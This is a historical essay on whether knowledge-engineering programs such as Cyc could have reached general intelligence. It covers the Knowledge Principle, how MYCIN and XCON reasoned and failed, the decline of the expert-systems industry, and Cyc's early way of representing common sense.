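# Whether knowledge-engineering programs like Cyc could have reached general intelligence

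## The plan to build intelligence by writing down knowledge

Symbolic AI manipulates explicit, human-readable symbols according to rules. From the 1970s to the 1990s, many AI researchers expected to build intelligent machines by having people write down what they know as logical statements and rules, from which a program would draw conclusions. The most ambitious attempt was Cyc, which the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to give a computer the everyday knowledge that adults share. No public evidence shows that Cyc ever became generally intelligent. It is harder to settle whether Cyc or a similar program could have, and how close anyone came.

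The idea got a long trial, since Lenat worked on Cyc for about forty years. But few outsiders saw the results, so much of the evidence comes from the people who built the system. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, the software developer Stephen Wolfram recalls that Lenat promised him access several times but never sent it, and eventually admitted he worried that Wolfram would find the system "bogus". Yuxi Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, went through the archives and judged the project a failure. Liu found no evidence of general intelligence, and added that the secrecy of Lenat's company, Cycorp, had made matters worse. That secrecy doesn't prove Cycorp had nothing, but a company with a thinking machine would have had good reasons to show it.

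### Facts, rules and an engine

Suppose someone types three statements into a program:

- Fact: Mary is a person.
- Fact: Mary is eating.
- Rule: if a person is eating, that person is awake.

The program uses these to derive a fourth statement, that Mary is awake. Lenat (1995) lists the rule in *CYC* as one of a few samples of the knowledge in his system.

Each typed line is an assertion, which is either a single fact or a general rule. The knowledge base stores the assertions, and the inference engine is the part of the program that derives new conclusions from them. Here the engine looks for something that meets both conditions of the rule, finds Mary, puts her name in place of "a person", and derives a conclusion that other rules can use. Everything about eating and sleep is in the knowledge base, so the same engine would work just as well on rules about lungs.

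*The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes PUFF, a program that engineers at Stanford University built to diagnose lung disease from breathing tests. They took MYCIN, an earlier Stanford program for infectious diseases, removed the rules about infections and kept the rest as their inference engine. Working with a lung specialist on 100 carefully chosen cases, they wrote the specialist's reasoning out as rules, ran the program on more cases, and repaired the rules wherever the diagnosis was wrong. The specialist was sometimes surprised by what the existing rules implied. The engineers ended up with 55 rules. A typical one has four conditions about the patient's health and readings, and concludes with a strength of 0.9 that the disease is emphysema.

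On 150 cases that had not been used to write the rules, PUFF agreed with the human expert roughly 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on how exact a match the engineers required. Building PUFF took under 50 hours with the specialist and less than 20 person-weeks of engineering. Feigenbaum called this kind of work knowledge engineering, by which he meant eliciting what people know and writing it in a form a program can reason with. He had shortened the term from "epistemological engineering", which the British AI researcher Donald Michie had suggested.

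PUFF and MYCIN are expert systems, programs that advise in one narrow field by applying hand-written rules taken from specialists. The first expert system, according to the Computer History Museum's *Edward Feigenbaum*, was DENDRAL, which Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg began in 1965 to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Each system was meant to give expert-level help in one field, so no single expert system was a candidate for general intelligence. The label "expert system" suggested something grander, and Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik complained in *Expert Systems* (1986) that it had helped to feed unrealistic expectations.

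### The Knowledge Principle

Feigenbaum concluded from a decade of such programs that a program's power to solve problems comes primarily from its specialist knowledge, and only secondarily from how general or powerful its inference method is. Programs had to be "knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor". Many AI researchers had earlier expected that power to come from the reasoning method.

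Ten years later, in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) named this the Knowledge Principle, which holds that a system is highly competent at a task mainly because of the specific knowledge it can apply to that task. They stressed the word "specific". General methods apply everywhere, but on their own they leave far too many possibilities open.

Their main exhibit was a DENDRAL problem, to find every molecular structure that could have the formula C20H43N. The number of candidates falls as the program gets more to work with:

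| Information added | Candidate structures left |
|---|---|
| Topology (limits of three-dimensional space) | 42,867,912 |
| Valences (how many bonds each atom can form) | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectrograph readings | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance data | 1 |

With one candidate left, there is nothing to search. This is good evidence that knowledge can replace search, at least in a field where a program can list all the possible answers at the start. It also supports the emphasis on specific knowledge, because first principles of chemistry removed only about a sixth of the candidates that remained at that point, while narrow rules for reading two instruments removed nearly all the rest. But the instrument rows also add new measurements of the molecule, which would make the problem easier with any method,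 so some of the drop isn't due to knowledge in Feigenbaum's sense.

Lenat and Feigenbaum then proposed a stronger hypothesis, which they called "Knowledge Is All There Is". It holds that strategies for reasoning are themselves knowledge, which people can write down and a standard program can apply, so intelligent behaviour requires no sophisticated, undiscovered reasoning mechanism. If that is right, researchers already had the reasoning program they needed and lacked only the knowledge to put in it, and building a general intelligence becomes an enormous but familiar data-entry job. Lenat and Feigenbaum supported the hypothesis with little more than their judgement that researchers already understood deduction, induction and analogy well enough for knowledge to be the bottleneck.

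### From hand entry to reading to research

By Lenat and Feigenbaum's estimate, 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence at many useful tasks, provided the task was narrow. To cope with surprises a program would also need very general knowledge to fall back on and distant fields to draw analogies from, which they called the Breadth Hypothesis. Much of that general knowledge is common sense, the everyday knowledge that almost everyone has and almost no one writes down. They proposed to supply it in three stages:

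1. People enter a large, broad knowledge base by hand.
2. Once the program has enough knowledge, it learns faster by reading text and absorbing databases than people can type.
3. When it reaches the edge of what humanity knows there is nothing left to read, and it has to learn by doing research of its own.

Lenat thought a program could not start by learning from text, because it would already need knowledge to understand what it read. He illustrated this with two sentences, "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" and "The police arrested the demonstrators because they advocated violence." The grammar is identical, but "they" means the police in the first and the demonstrators in the second. A reader can tell only by already knowing something about police and demonstrations.

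Lenat had run into the same circular problem in his earlier work. His programs AM and Eurisko searched for new concepts, AM in mathematics and Eurisko in several fields, and he came to blame their limits on how little they knew at the start. He planned to "prime the pump" by writing about a million statements by hand. The term "knowledge pump" comes from this image and refers to the point at which Cyc would know enough to learn mainly by reading.

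Lenat and Feigenbaum drew the plan as a graph of learning speed against the amount known. Hand entry adds knowledge at a roughly constant rate h, because a person types at much the same pace however large the knowledge base is. Learning by reading adds it at a rate r(K), where K is the amount the program already knows. This rate starts near zero and rises with K. Hand entry is faster until K reaches some amount K*, where r(K*) = h. Beyond K*, the program's knowledge grows at the rate dK/dt = r(K) without hand entry, and if r keeps rising with K, the growth accelerates.

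The plan works only if K* exists and people can reach it by entering knowledge by hand. Nobody had measured it. By Lenat and Feigenbaum's account, every program written up to then, including AM and Eurisko, contained so little knowledge that its learning curve was still more or less flat, so they had to guess the rest of the curve's shape. They thought that under a million frames (a frame is a bundle of facts about one concept) would improve performance significantly, and that writing them would take about a decade. The system would then learn by reading for perhaps another decade, and end up with "human-level breadth and depth of knowledge".

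Lenat and Feigenbaum were fairly open about how much of this was a guess. They claimed "overwhelming" evidence for the Knowledge Principle and "strong" evidence for the need for breadth, but only a "moderate basis" for the three stages and no more than "suggestive" evidence that anyone could carry them out before the century ended. In 1995, Lenat wrote that he had known from the start that there was little chance of success. They proposed to build the knowledge base and see what happened. Under their view of science, this was a strength, since no cheaper experiment could locate the crossing.

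### Cyc and the Fifth Generation project

Lenat and Mary Shepherd began that experiment in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) described the aim as a large knowledge base of real-world facts and rules of thumb, to be built over the next decade, along with efficient methods for reasoning over it. They hoped it would fix two problems with expert systems. The systems were brittle, meaning they tended to fail badly, and without detecting the failure, just outside the cases their authors foresaw. Getting knowledge out of people and into a program was also slow and costly, a problem known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Cyc was meant from the start to be the first stage of the route, with later stages to follow.

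By Wolfram's account, American industry and government had just set up the MCC consortium to counter the Fifth Generation Computer project, which Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started in 1982. The ministry's planning committee, under Tohru Moto-oka, considered two rival proposals. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Japanese Computer Pioneers*, Moto-oka chose the one from Kazuhiro Fuchi's group, which wanted machines that draw many inferences in parallel. Fuchi then became research director of the new Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), which ran the project.

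ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes a future computer whose core function is logical inference using knowledge bases. The computer would use many processors at once, and its software would be written in logic programming, in which a program is a set of logical statements. The stated aim covered the inference engine and its hardware but not writing down common sense, so the Japanese project is mostly evidence about whether faster reasoning would have helped, and much less about whether Lenat's knowledge pump could have worked.

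### What counts as general intelligence, and as close to it

General intelligence here means the ability to learn and handle new tasks across fields, at about human level, without builders adding knowledge for each task. Lenat and Feigenbaum's target was a little different because they stated it as an amount of knowledge. A program could hold everything an adult knows and still fail to use it on a problem nobody had prepared it for.

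The condition about builders is the most important part of the definition. PUFF fails it because engineers wrote every one of its rules for lungs. A far broader system would also fail it if each new customer needed a team to write new rules. A new employee who reads the manual and asks a few questions passes. Stage one therefore could not have produced general intelligence by itself, however large the knowledge base grew. Stage three goes beyond what the definition requires, since most people never extend human knowledge. General intelligence depended on whether the program could reach stage two and then use what it had read.

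A program that never got there might still have been close, but "close" can mean quite different things.

The simplest meaning is the capability a program has already shown on problems its builders had not worked through beforehand. PUFF's performance on 150 new cases is evidence of such capability within one field. The size of a knowledge base is not evidence of it, because even a million statements may not give a program that ability.

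Another meaning is the rate of improvement. A weak program that is getting better quickly may be nearer the goal than a strong one that has stalled. The improvement has to be in what the program can do, per year or per assertion added. Lenat and Feigenbaum predicted that, up to the point of competence, each added piece of knowledge improves the program more than the one before. A broad knowledge base on its way to success should therefore gain more from each addition as it grows.

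A final question is whether the remaining obstacles had known solutions. If they did, the project needed only labour and money, and a planner could estimate when it would finish. Lenat and Feigenbaum listed time, space, belief and counterfactuals among the things that nobody yet knew how to represent well. For the problem of finding relevant analogies in a huge knowledge base without enormous searches, they proposed to "finesse it for now" and wait for the system to grow until the true nature of the problem became clear. They regarded all of these as engineering problems, but they made that judgement before anyone had tried at scale. It needs checking for each obstacle, because entering more knowledge does not solve a problem that nobody has a method for.

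## How expert systems reasoned and why they broke outside their field

Lenat and Feigenbaum could be confident in the Knowledge Principle because a few expert systems had already matched specialists on hard problems by the time Cyc started in 1984. Their builders had also begun to see where the systems failed.

DENDRAL, the oldest of these programs, had an unusually clear-cut task because its rules for interpreting laboratory readings involved no uncertainty. Much of its chemical knowledge was written in ordinary program code, which Bobrow and colleagues thought practical because the knowledge needed to interpret such readings hardly changes. The AI researcher Allen Newell recalls in the *Foreword* to a book on MYCIN that an offshoot called Meta-DENDRAL learned rules of its own, though only in the same area of chemistry.

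Doctors treating infections are rarely that certain. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in the same book, the specialists who supplied MYCIN's rules used words such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". MYCIN therefore had to weigh evidence as well as chain rules together.

### A MYCIN consultation

Every MYCIN consultation started from a single goal rule. If the patient had an organism that required therapy, and MYCIN had also considered organisms that no culture had revealed, it would list the drugs that might work and choose the best. Otherwise, it would report that the patient needed no treatment. The whole consultation resulted from MYCIN's attempt to apply this rule to the patient.

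The inference engine worked from the goal back towards the evidence, which AI researchers call backward chaining. A typical chain ran like this:

1. The goal rule depends on whether an organism requires therapy. MYCIN looked up the rules that could settle this and found two.
2. Under one of them, an organism requires therapy if it is associated with significant disease. Five further rules could establish whether it was.
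3. Under one of those five, an organism is probably significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile. So MYCIN needed to know where the sample came from.
4. No rule drew conclusions about that, so MYCIN asked the doctor.
5. The engine then worked back up the chain, accepting or rejecting each waiting rule.

For laboratory results, MYCIN asked the doctor first and used its rules only if the doctor didn't know the answer. It also dropped a rule as soon as one condition failed, so it never asked questions needed only for the remaining conditions.

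The book's *Appendix* follows a June 1978 session about a real patient, a 34-year-old man whom doctors at Stanford had treated without the program's advice. He had a persistent headache and abnormal neurological signs, and a smear of his spinal fluid showed no organisms. MYCIN concluded from the first answers that he had meningitis. At question 35 it asked whether he had caught the infection in hospital, and the user typed "WHY". MYCIN displayed the rule it was trying to apply. It had already established that the meningitis was bacterial, that the smear showed no organisms, and that the patient was more than ten days old and had not had neurosurgery. If he had also caught the infection in hospital, the rule gave evidence of strength 0.75 for *E. coli* and weaker evidence for several other bacteria.

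After asking 43 questions, MYCIN named four bacteria that the treatment should cover, recommended ampicillin with gentamicin, and calculated the doses from the patient's weight. The user then ruled out ampicillin, and MYCIN substituted penicillin. This design made explanations easy to produce, since the program only had to print the rules it was using. A doctor could check each step, although the rules did not include the reasons why they were true.

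### Adding up uncertain evidence

MYCIN attached a certainty factor to each conclusion, a number from −1 (definitely false) to +1 (definitely true), with 0 meaning no evidence or evenly balanced evidence. Rules had certainty factors too. One rule, with a certainty factor of 0.8, concluded that an organism belonged to the enterobacteria, the family that includes *E. coli*, if the organism was gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and aerobic.

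Suppose those three conditions have certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. MYCIN takes the lowest, 0.6, and multiplies it by the rule's certainty, 0.8, which gives 0.48. If any condition's certainty had been 0.2 or below, MYCIN would have treated that condition as false and dropped the rule.

Now suppose a second rule supports the same conclusion with strength 0.5. For two certainty factors x and y, the combined value is:

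- x + y(1 − x), if both are positive
- x + y(1 + x), if both are negative
- (x + y) / (1 − min(|x|, |y|)), if they have opposite signs

Together, the two rules give 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74. The second rule closes half of the remaining gap to certainty. If a third rule counts against the conclusion with strength −0.4, the result falls to 0.34 / 0.6, or about 0.57.

MYCIN's formula for combining evidence for and against a conclusion replaced an earlier one that simply subtracted the evidence against from the evidence for. Under the earlier formula, eight or nine good rules could bring a conclusion to 0.999, but a single contrary rule of strength 0.8 would cut it to 0.199, just under the threshold, and MYCIN would discard it. Bill van Melle, a member of the project, changed the formula in about 1977. With the new one, the same conclusion stays above 0.99.

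The formula for combining agreeing rules has a weakness that nobody repaired, although a different method later solved the problem. The formula treats each rule as independent evidence, so n rules of equal strength c combine to 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ, which approaches certainty quickly. Five rules of strength 0.3 already give 0.83, which is too high if all five respond to different signs of the same underlying fact. MYCIN's designers knew of this and other theoretical objections but kept the system because its advice was good. Edward Shortliffe, who had developed certainty factors while writing his thesis, later helped set out their limits. His paper with Heckerman, *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, concluded that belief networks, which rest on probability theory, overcome many of them.

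### MYCIN against the specialists

An earlier test of MYCIN had been hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the program and disagreed about the right treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) therefore ran a blinded test, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment for every case from the same written summaries. The researchers also included the treatment each patient had actually received.

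Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the 100 prescriptions, which came in random order and in a standard format. They did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases a majority accepted (out of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
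| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but its lead over the best faculty member was two ratings out of 80. With only ten cases, the safer conclusion is that it performed about as well as the specialists. Disagreement among the judges also lowered everyone's scores. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, as four of the judges would have done, but the other four marked it unacceptable because they wanted a second drug as well.

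This is still strong evidence for the Knowledge Principle. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN book, it was somewhat surprising that a method as simple and well known as backward chaining was enough for expert performance. But every patient in the test had meningitis, and a person had already written a tidy summary of each illness. Yu and colleagues measured how well MYCIN treated meningitis, not whether it would have detected a case outside its field.

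The team had intended to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and retired its knowledge base on infectious diseases in 1978. Practical problems kept it off the wards, not the quality of its advice. A doctor who wanted that advice would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the shared research machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour. The team considered linking the computers but lacked the resources, and the research machine wasn't reliable enough for hospital use. Faster machines and shared records could have fixed most of this, so MYCIN's absence from the clinic is weak evidence of the limits of hand-written rules.

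### XCON and the cost of change

XCON went into daily use at the Digital Equipment Corporation, which sold its VAX computers as collections of around 90 components. Somebody had to check that each order was complete and work out how the parts fitted together. Three attempts to automate this had failed, at least partly because conventional programs were hard to change as their programmers learned more. In 1978 Digital began a fourth attempt with John McDermott's group at Carnegie Mellon University. The resulting program was called R1 until Digital renamed it XCON.

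The XCON prototype that Digital tested in early 1980 had about 750 rules and a database of some 4,000 parts. It made mistakes, and people at Digital who had expected an "expert" nearly cancelled it three times. By 1986, after more than 50 person-years of work, XCON had about 3,500 rules and configured over 97 percent of orders for the VAX-11 line. Orders went out faster and with fewer errors. Customers paid only once their machines were working, so Digital received its money sooner. The factory also benefited, unexpectedly, because XCON's configurations were more uniform than the ones people had produced.

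Bobrow and colleagues broke down what some 2,500 added rules were for:

| Purpose of the added rules | Share |
|---|---|
| Major refinements of existing knowledge | Just under 40% |
| Support for new types of computer | About 35% |
| New tasks, such as laying out cables | About 15% |
| Minor refinements to the output | About 10% |

Roughly half of the new rules therefore went into doing the original job properly. Extrapolating from a prototype is risky. The first 750 rules had produced a program that looked like a configurer, but Digital needed well over a thousand more to make it dependable.

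The upkeep had no natural end, because Digital kept changing its products. It cost $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars, according to Feigenbaum, who gave the figure at a meeting of expert-systems pioneers transcribed in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018). Bobrow and colleagues judged the expense well worth it. The figure doesn't carry over directly to a program like Cyc, because a list of computer parts goes out of date much faster than the fact that people sleep at night.

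### Why each new rule is harder to add

Interaction between rules is the problem that does carry over. Rules were only partly independent, although their appeal was that an expert could add or correct one without touching the rest. A set of 750 rules contains about 281,000 pairs, and a set of 3,500 contains about 6.1 million. In most pairs the two rules never affect each other, but an author who adds a rule has to find the pairs in which they do.

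XCON's rules explicitly depended on each other. A typical rule applied only during a certain stage, such as fitting modules into a box, and started another stage in which other rules applied. Changing when a stage began could alter the behavior of every rule in it. Fixing a reported fault sometimes required Digital's staff to redesign a whole set of rules because of how a new rule interacted with the existing ones.

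In MYCIN, the same knowledge could give a conclusion different strengths depending on how the author divided it into rules. Suppose any one of three findings supports a conclusion with strength 0.5, and a patient has all three. A single rule with "or" between the findings gives the conclusion a strength of 0.5, while three separate rules give it 0.875. An author can therefore choose a sensible number for each rule and still get a combined strength that no expert would endorse.

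The team argued about this in February 1976, and *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reprints the e-mails. Victor Yu, the physician writing the meningitis rules, used many small certainty factors, such as 0.05 and 0.1, which counted only if enough of them added up to pass the 0.2 threshold. William Clancey objected that some combinations would make no medical sense, and that a doctor who saw all the findings together would stop and ask what was going on. Jan Aikins wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without damaging Yu's system.

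Clancey and Greg Cooper later tested how much MYCIN's results depended on exact certainty factors by rounding every rule's factor to a coarser scale and rerunning the ten meningitis cases. With four steps between 0 and 1, the recommended therapy changed in only one case. With two steps, which left 0.5 and 1 as the only positive values, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases but the therapy in only three. MYCIN was therefore less sensitive to the exact numbers than feared. But its chains of reasoning were short, most conclusions came from a single rule, and one antibiotic often kills many kinds of bacteria, so a wrong diagnosis could still lead to the right drug. A program with longer chains would be more sensitive to imprecise certainty factors.

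The rules also left out knowledge. In MYCIN, a definition, a statistical correlation and a causal law all took the same if-then form. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that such rules compress models of disease, and that writing out the structure and strategy behind them makes a system easier to understand and modify. Otherwise, a newcomer changing a rule has to guess why its author included each condition. Richer representations can help, so this was more a weakness of early expert systems than of written knowledge in general.

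### Brittleness

Lenat's favourite illustration of brittleness was a medical program that someone asks about a rusty car. The program asks whether there are spots on the surface and whether they are reddish-brown. The user answers yes to both, and the program might then diagnose measles. Its rules don't distinguish a car from a patient, because its developers assumed that only patients would come up. The answer looks exactly like a correct diagnosis, so the user gets no warning.

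MYCIN could handle input errors that its builders had foreseen. In the 1978 session, the user typed "MAEL" for the patient's sex and entered a duration in hours instead of days, and the program corrected the spelling and converted the units. But MYCIN could ask whether a male patient was pregnant until its programmers remembered to add the fact that men don't get pregnant, which no doctor would think to mention. Similarly, Patrick Winston, a former president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American that if an error led an expert system to suggest a barrel of penicillin, the program would have no way to detect that this was absurd.

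A programmer can easily fix any one of these by adding a rule about pregnancy, a maximum dose, or a first question about whether the patient is alive. But each fix covers a case that somebody has already thought of. MYCIN's field was also closed in a way that everyday life isn't, because the program chose among 120 named organisms. *Major Lessons from This Work* recommends the method for problems with a fixed list of possible answers, a limited vocabulary and a single snapshot of the data.

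Moving an expert system to a new field meant writing a new knowledge base. *Experience Using EMYCIN* (Bennett and Engelmore, 1981) describes two systems built on MYCIN's engine without its medical rules. SACON used 170 rules to advise engineers on how to set up a computer simulation of, for example, a Boeing 747 wing. CLOT used 63 rules, which came from a third-year medical student, to diagnose bleeding disorders. The engine worked for both, as it had for PUFF. But neither program could fall back on anything outside its own rules, and SACON's rules were no use for diagnosing bleeding disorders.

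### Exceptions and unchanged facts

Adding a condition that the patient must be a living human being would exclude the rusty car, but not an actor in stage make-up or a child who has been playing with a red pen. No practical rule can list all its exceptions, which the American computer scientist John McCarthy called the qualification problem. For example, turning the key starts a car unless the battery is flat, the tank is empty, or somebody has stuffed a potato into the exhaust pipe. People assume the key will start the car without checking for these exceptions, but change their minds at once if they notice one.

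Certainty factors partly dealt with exceptions to rules. A rule with strength 0.7 allows for exceptions without listing them, which works well if exceptions are rare and cases are typical. However, the strength stays at 0.7 even when a case is clearly an exception, unless somebody has written another rule to recognise it. MYCIN could therefore be right about most patients and still have no general way to detect unusual ones.

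The frame problem, which McCarthy and the British researcher Patrick Hayes described in 1969, is the difficulty of specifying in logic what an action leaves unchanged. If a program moves a lamp from a desk to a shelf, a rule can state that the lamp is now on the shelf. But it doesn't follow logically that the lamp is still green, that the desk is still in the room, or that Paris is still in France. The most direct approach is to write a statement for every combination of an action and a fact it doesn't change. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 kinds of fact, that comes to nearly 100,000 statements, because each action changes only a few facts.

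Expert systems mostly avoided the frame problem. MYCIN reasoned about a patient at one moment, so nothing changed while it worked. XCON updated its description of the computer as it added parts and left the rest of the description unchanged. This works when the programmers know all the effects of every action. It fails when an action has side effects that nobody listed, such as when someone moves a tray and the cups on it move too. By the early 1990s logicians had found much more compact ways to state what stays the same, but these also covered only actions whose effects someone had already listed.

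These were manageable nuisances for a narrow program, but a program with common sense would run into them constantly, because almost all everyday rules have exceptions and almost all everyday situations change. Cyc's remedy was to write rules as defaults, which hold unless something contradicts them, and to confine each rule to particular contexts.

### Why the industry declined

Expert-system companies sold inference engines and tools for writing rules without waiting for a solution, and for a few years their sales grew fast. Brad Allen, who worked at Inference, one of these companies, told the 2018 meeting that it was earning a million dollars a month soon after its product shipped. He called this an illusion, because the buyers were early adopters and government money had inflated demand. The market shrank after about 1987.

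The most visible casualty was the Lisp machine, a workstation designed to run Lisp, the programming language used for much AI work. In 1986 Bobrow and colleagues still thought Lisp machines had a good future. They suggested that with the latest models, XCON's builders might not have had to rewrite its rule language, whose Lisp version was too slow. But general-purpose workstations could soon run Lisp well enough for much less money, and the market for the specialised machines collapsed.

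That hurt firms that had tied their products to Lisp machines, since switching was expensive, but it can't be the main explanation for the wider decline. Vendors of tools for mainframes and personal computers did not depend on Lisp machines, yet they lost their market at about the same time, as Paul Harmon, who wrote a newsletter on the industry, pointed out in the Computer History Museum discussion.

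The pioneers disagreed about why demand for expert systems fell. Harmon thought that few companies had ever needed them, and that thirty years without renewed demand had settled the matter. Lenat and Peter Friedland, a founder in the field, rejected this. Lenat blamed tools that were too hard to use. Customers switched off most of the sophisticated features they had bought, and what remained did too little to make the work worthwhile. Others blamed weak chief executives, the lack of common standards, and corporate IT departments that refused to install anything unfamiliar. At Shell, for example, the IT manager thought Feigenbaum was crazy when he tried to sell to the department.

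Acquiring knowledge was a recurring problem. Feigenbaum once asked the head of Fujitsu's laboratories what to tell Americans about expert systems, and was told that it was "too hard to get the knowledge". Interviewing experts was slow, and what they supplied could be out of date in a year or two. Feigenbaum's own principle was that the power lies in the knowledge, and he concluded from it that the industry had been offering customers the less valuable part: "We were selling reasoning, not answers."

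Denny Brown's group at Teknowledge built a program to detect fraud in loans to car dealers. When a dealer's bankruptcy cost the lender $8 million, the group ran the unfinished program on the old accounts, and it found the problem in records from about a year before the collapse. But the group needed Stanford graduates with master's degrees in AI to build such systems. Good applications could repay their cost several times over without creating a mass market for the tools, because few customers could do the difficult part of building a system themselves.

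### Whether the methods failed or were absorbed

Feigenbaum and several others at the meeting believed that the industry had disappeared because its methods had become part of ordinary software. He remembered that some engineers from the database company Oracle came to one of his tutorials in the mid-1980s and decided by the afternoon coffee break that they could build the technique into their own product without his company.

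Some of the evidence for this is weak. Feigenbaum cited 180,000 search results for the phrase "business rules", and Friedland counted more than 400 phone apps with "assistant" in their names, which shows very little about how those apps work. They were also assessing their own life's work. Harmon's account is more convincing, partly because he was the one arguing that the market had never existed. He described former expert-system vendors who found new customers in banks and government agencies. He had heard that Wells Fargo had a team of 300 people working on rules. Several of the vendors later became part of companies selling business-process management software.

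The claim that ordinary software absorbed expert systems is largely right, so it is too simple to say that they failed. But ordinary software took over only the parts that worked in a narrow field, and Feigenbaum conceded that the full inference engine and the full expert system did not survive. Harmon added that these customers' rules mostly came from procedures already written in manuals, which are far easier to capture than an expert's judgement. A bank can tolerate a brittle program as long as its staff decide which cases the program handles.

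## How Cyc represented common sense

Lenat and colleagues regarded brittleness as a limit on all large software, not only on expert systems. A bank can keep unsuitable cases away from a brittle program, but Lenat wanted a program that did not need this protection. He and his colleagues sought to fix brittleness by supplying the general knowledge that narrow programs lacked.

Three general statements would have stopped the medical program from diagnosing measles in a rusty car:

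- A car is an artifact.
- No artifact is a living thing.
- Only living things catch diseases.

A specialist writing about measles would never think to include these rules. In a shared knowledge base, somebody has to write them only once, and they would also stop another program from prescribing penicillin for a boat.

### From encyclopedia articles to what they leave out

At first the team meant to get this knowledge from an encyclopedia. They estimated that there were about 400 kinds of article and aimed to encode one of each kind by 1988. They planned to then cover 30,000 articles by 1993, mostly by copying the most similar finished article and editing it.

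By 1990 Cyc's developers had changed their minds about what to encode, moving from the contents of encyclopedia articles to the knowledge the articles assume. An encyclopedia leaves out what its readers already know, and a program needs that knowledge to understand the articles. Lenat described the change as a move "from the black to the white", meaning from the printed words to the white space around them.

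Lenat set an early test with two sentences: "Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened." Neither sentence states that the death caused the sadness. To work that out, a reader has to know that people can grieve only for deaths they have heard about, that the two men had fought on opposite sides, and that a general may still respect an old enemy. Lenat and a few collaborators wrote out the concepts needed on sheets of paper that covered about 150 feet of wall.

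Lenat gave more examples in 1995: you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, and you cannot remember events that have not happened yet. Stating such things would confuse or insult most people, so they rarely appear in print, even in children's books.

### Categories

The team wrote this knowledge in CycL, a logical language that they developed for the purpose. Each statement goes in brackets, with the relation first. Here are three, without the "#$" that CycL puts in front of every name:

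```
(isa Socrates MaleHuman)
(genls MaleHuman Human)
(implies (isa ?X Human) (Mortal ?X))
```

The relation "isa" places an individual in a category, and "genls" places one category inside a wider one. The question mark in "?X" marks a variable. Cyc derives from the first two lines that Socrates is human, and from the third that he is mortal.

A knowledge base's ontology is the system of categories into which it sorts everything it describes. The top category in Cyc's ontology, Thing, contains everything. Below it are very general categories, then mid-level ones such as languages and military organisations, then the details of particular fields.

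Cyc's developers used categories to reduce the number of rules they had to write. By 1995, Cyc had about a thousand occupations. Instead of writing close to a million rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons", the developers wrote one assertion that any two professions are probably independent unless one is a specialised form of the other, plus about a thousand of the form "surgeons are doctors". Lenat called the exact number of assertions a red herring because a better-organised knowledge base can hold the same knowledge in fewer statements.

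Categories also prevent rules from being applied to the wrong kinds of things. A researcher working on another program once represented "X fell" as "gravity carried X downward". The program also had a rule that anyone who falls into a river drowns if they cannot swim and have no friends to rescue them. Gravity has no arms, legs or friends, so when it carried X into a river, the program inferred that gravity had drowned. Each rule looks reasonable alone, and restricting the drowning rule to animals prevents the mistake.

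### Events as objects

Suppose someone wants to enter "John gave Mary a book last August". The obvious translation uses a relation with three places:

```
(gave John Mary Book134)
```

A relation "gave" with three places, for the giver, the recipient and the book, cannot record the date. A fourth place could hold it, but recording that the gift happened in a library would require a fifth, and recording that the book was a birthday present would require a sixth. Each change would also affect the statements that already use the relation.

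Cyc's authors borrowed a solution from the American philosopher Donald Davidson and treated the event itself as an object. With simplified names, the sentence becomes:

```
(isa Giving001 GivingEvent)
(giver Giving001 John)
(recipient Giving001 Mary)
(objectGiven Giving001 Book134)
(isa Book134 Book)
(dateOfEvent Giving001 August1994)
```

Another author can now add the library or the birthday without changing these lines, or leave out the giver if nobody knows who it was. General rules also become easier to write. If giving, selling and posting are all kinds of transfer, one rule, that the recipient ends up with the object, covers all three.

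The last line is right only if the speaker said "last August" between, say, September 1994 and July 1995. Someone hearing the English sentence has to work out the date, but for Cyc somebody had to do this before entering it, since automatic translation from English remained a separate and harder problem.

### From frames to logic

Cyc originally stored its knowledge in frames, as AM and Eurisko had. A frame for Austin would have slots for facts such as its state and its population, each filled with a value. This works well for simple facts about one thing, but Lenat listed several kinds of everyday statement that fit badly:

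- "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" relates three things at once.
- "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize" contains one attitude inside another.
- "Every married person married someone" is about everybody and leaves the partner unnamed.
- The assertion about seeing noses has more exceptions than the one about seeing hearts, which is a statement about other statements.

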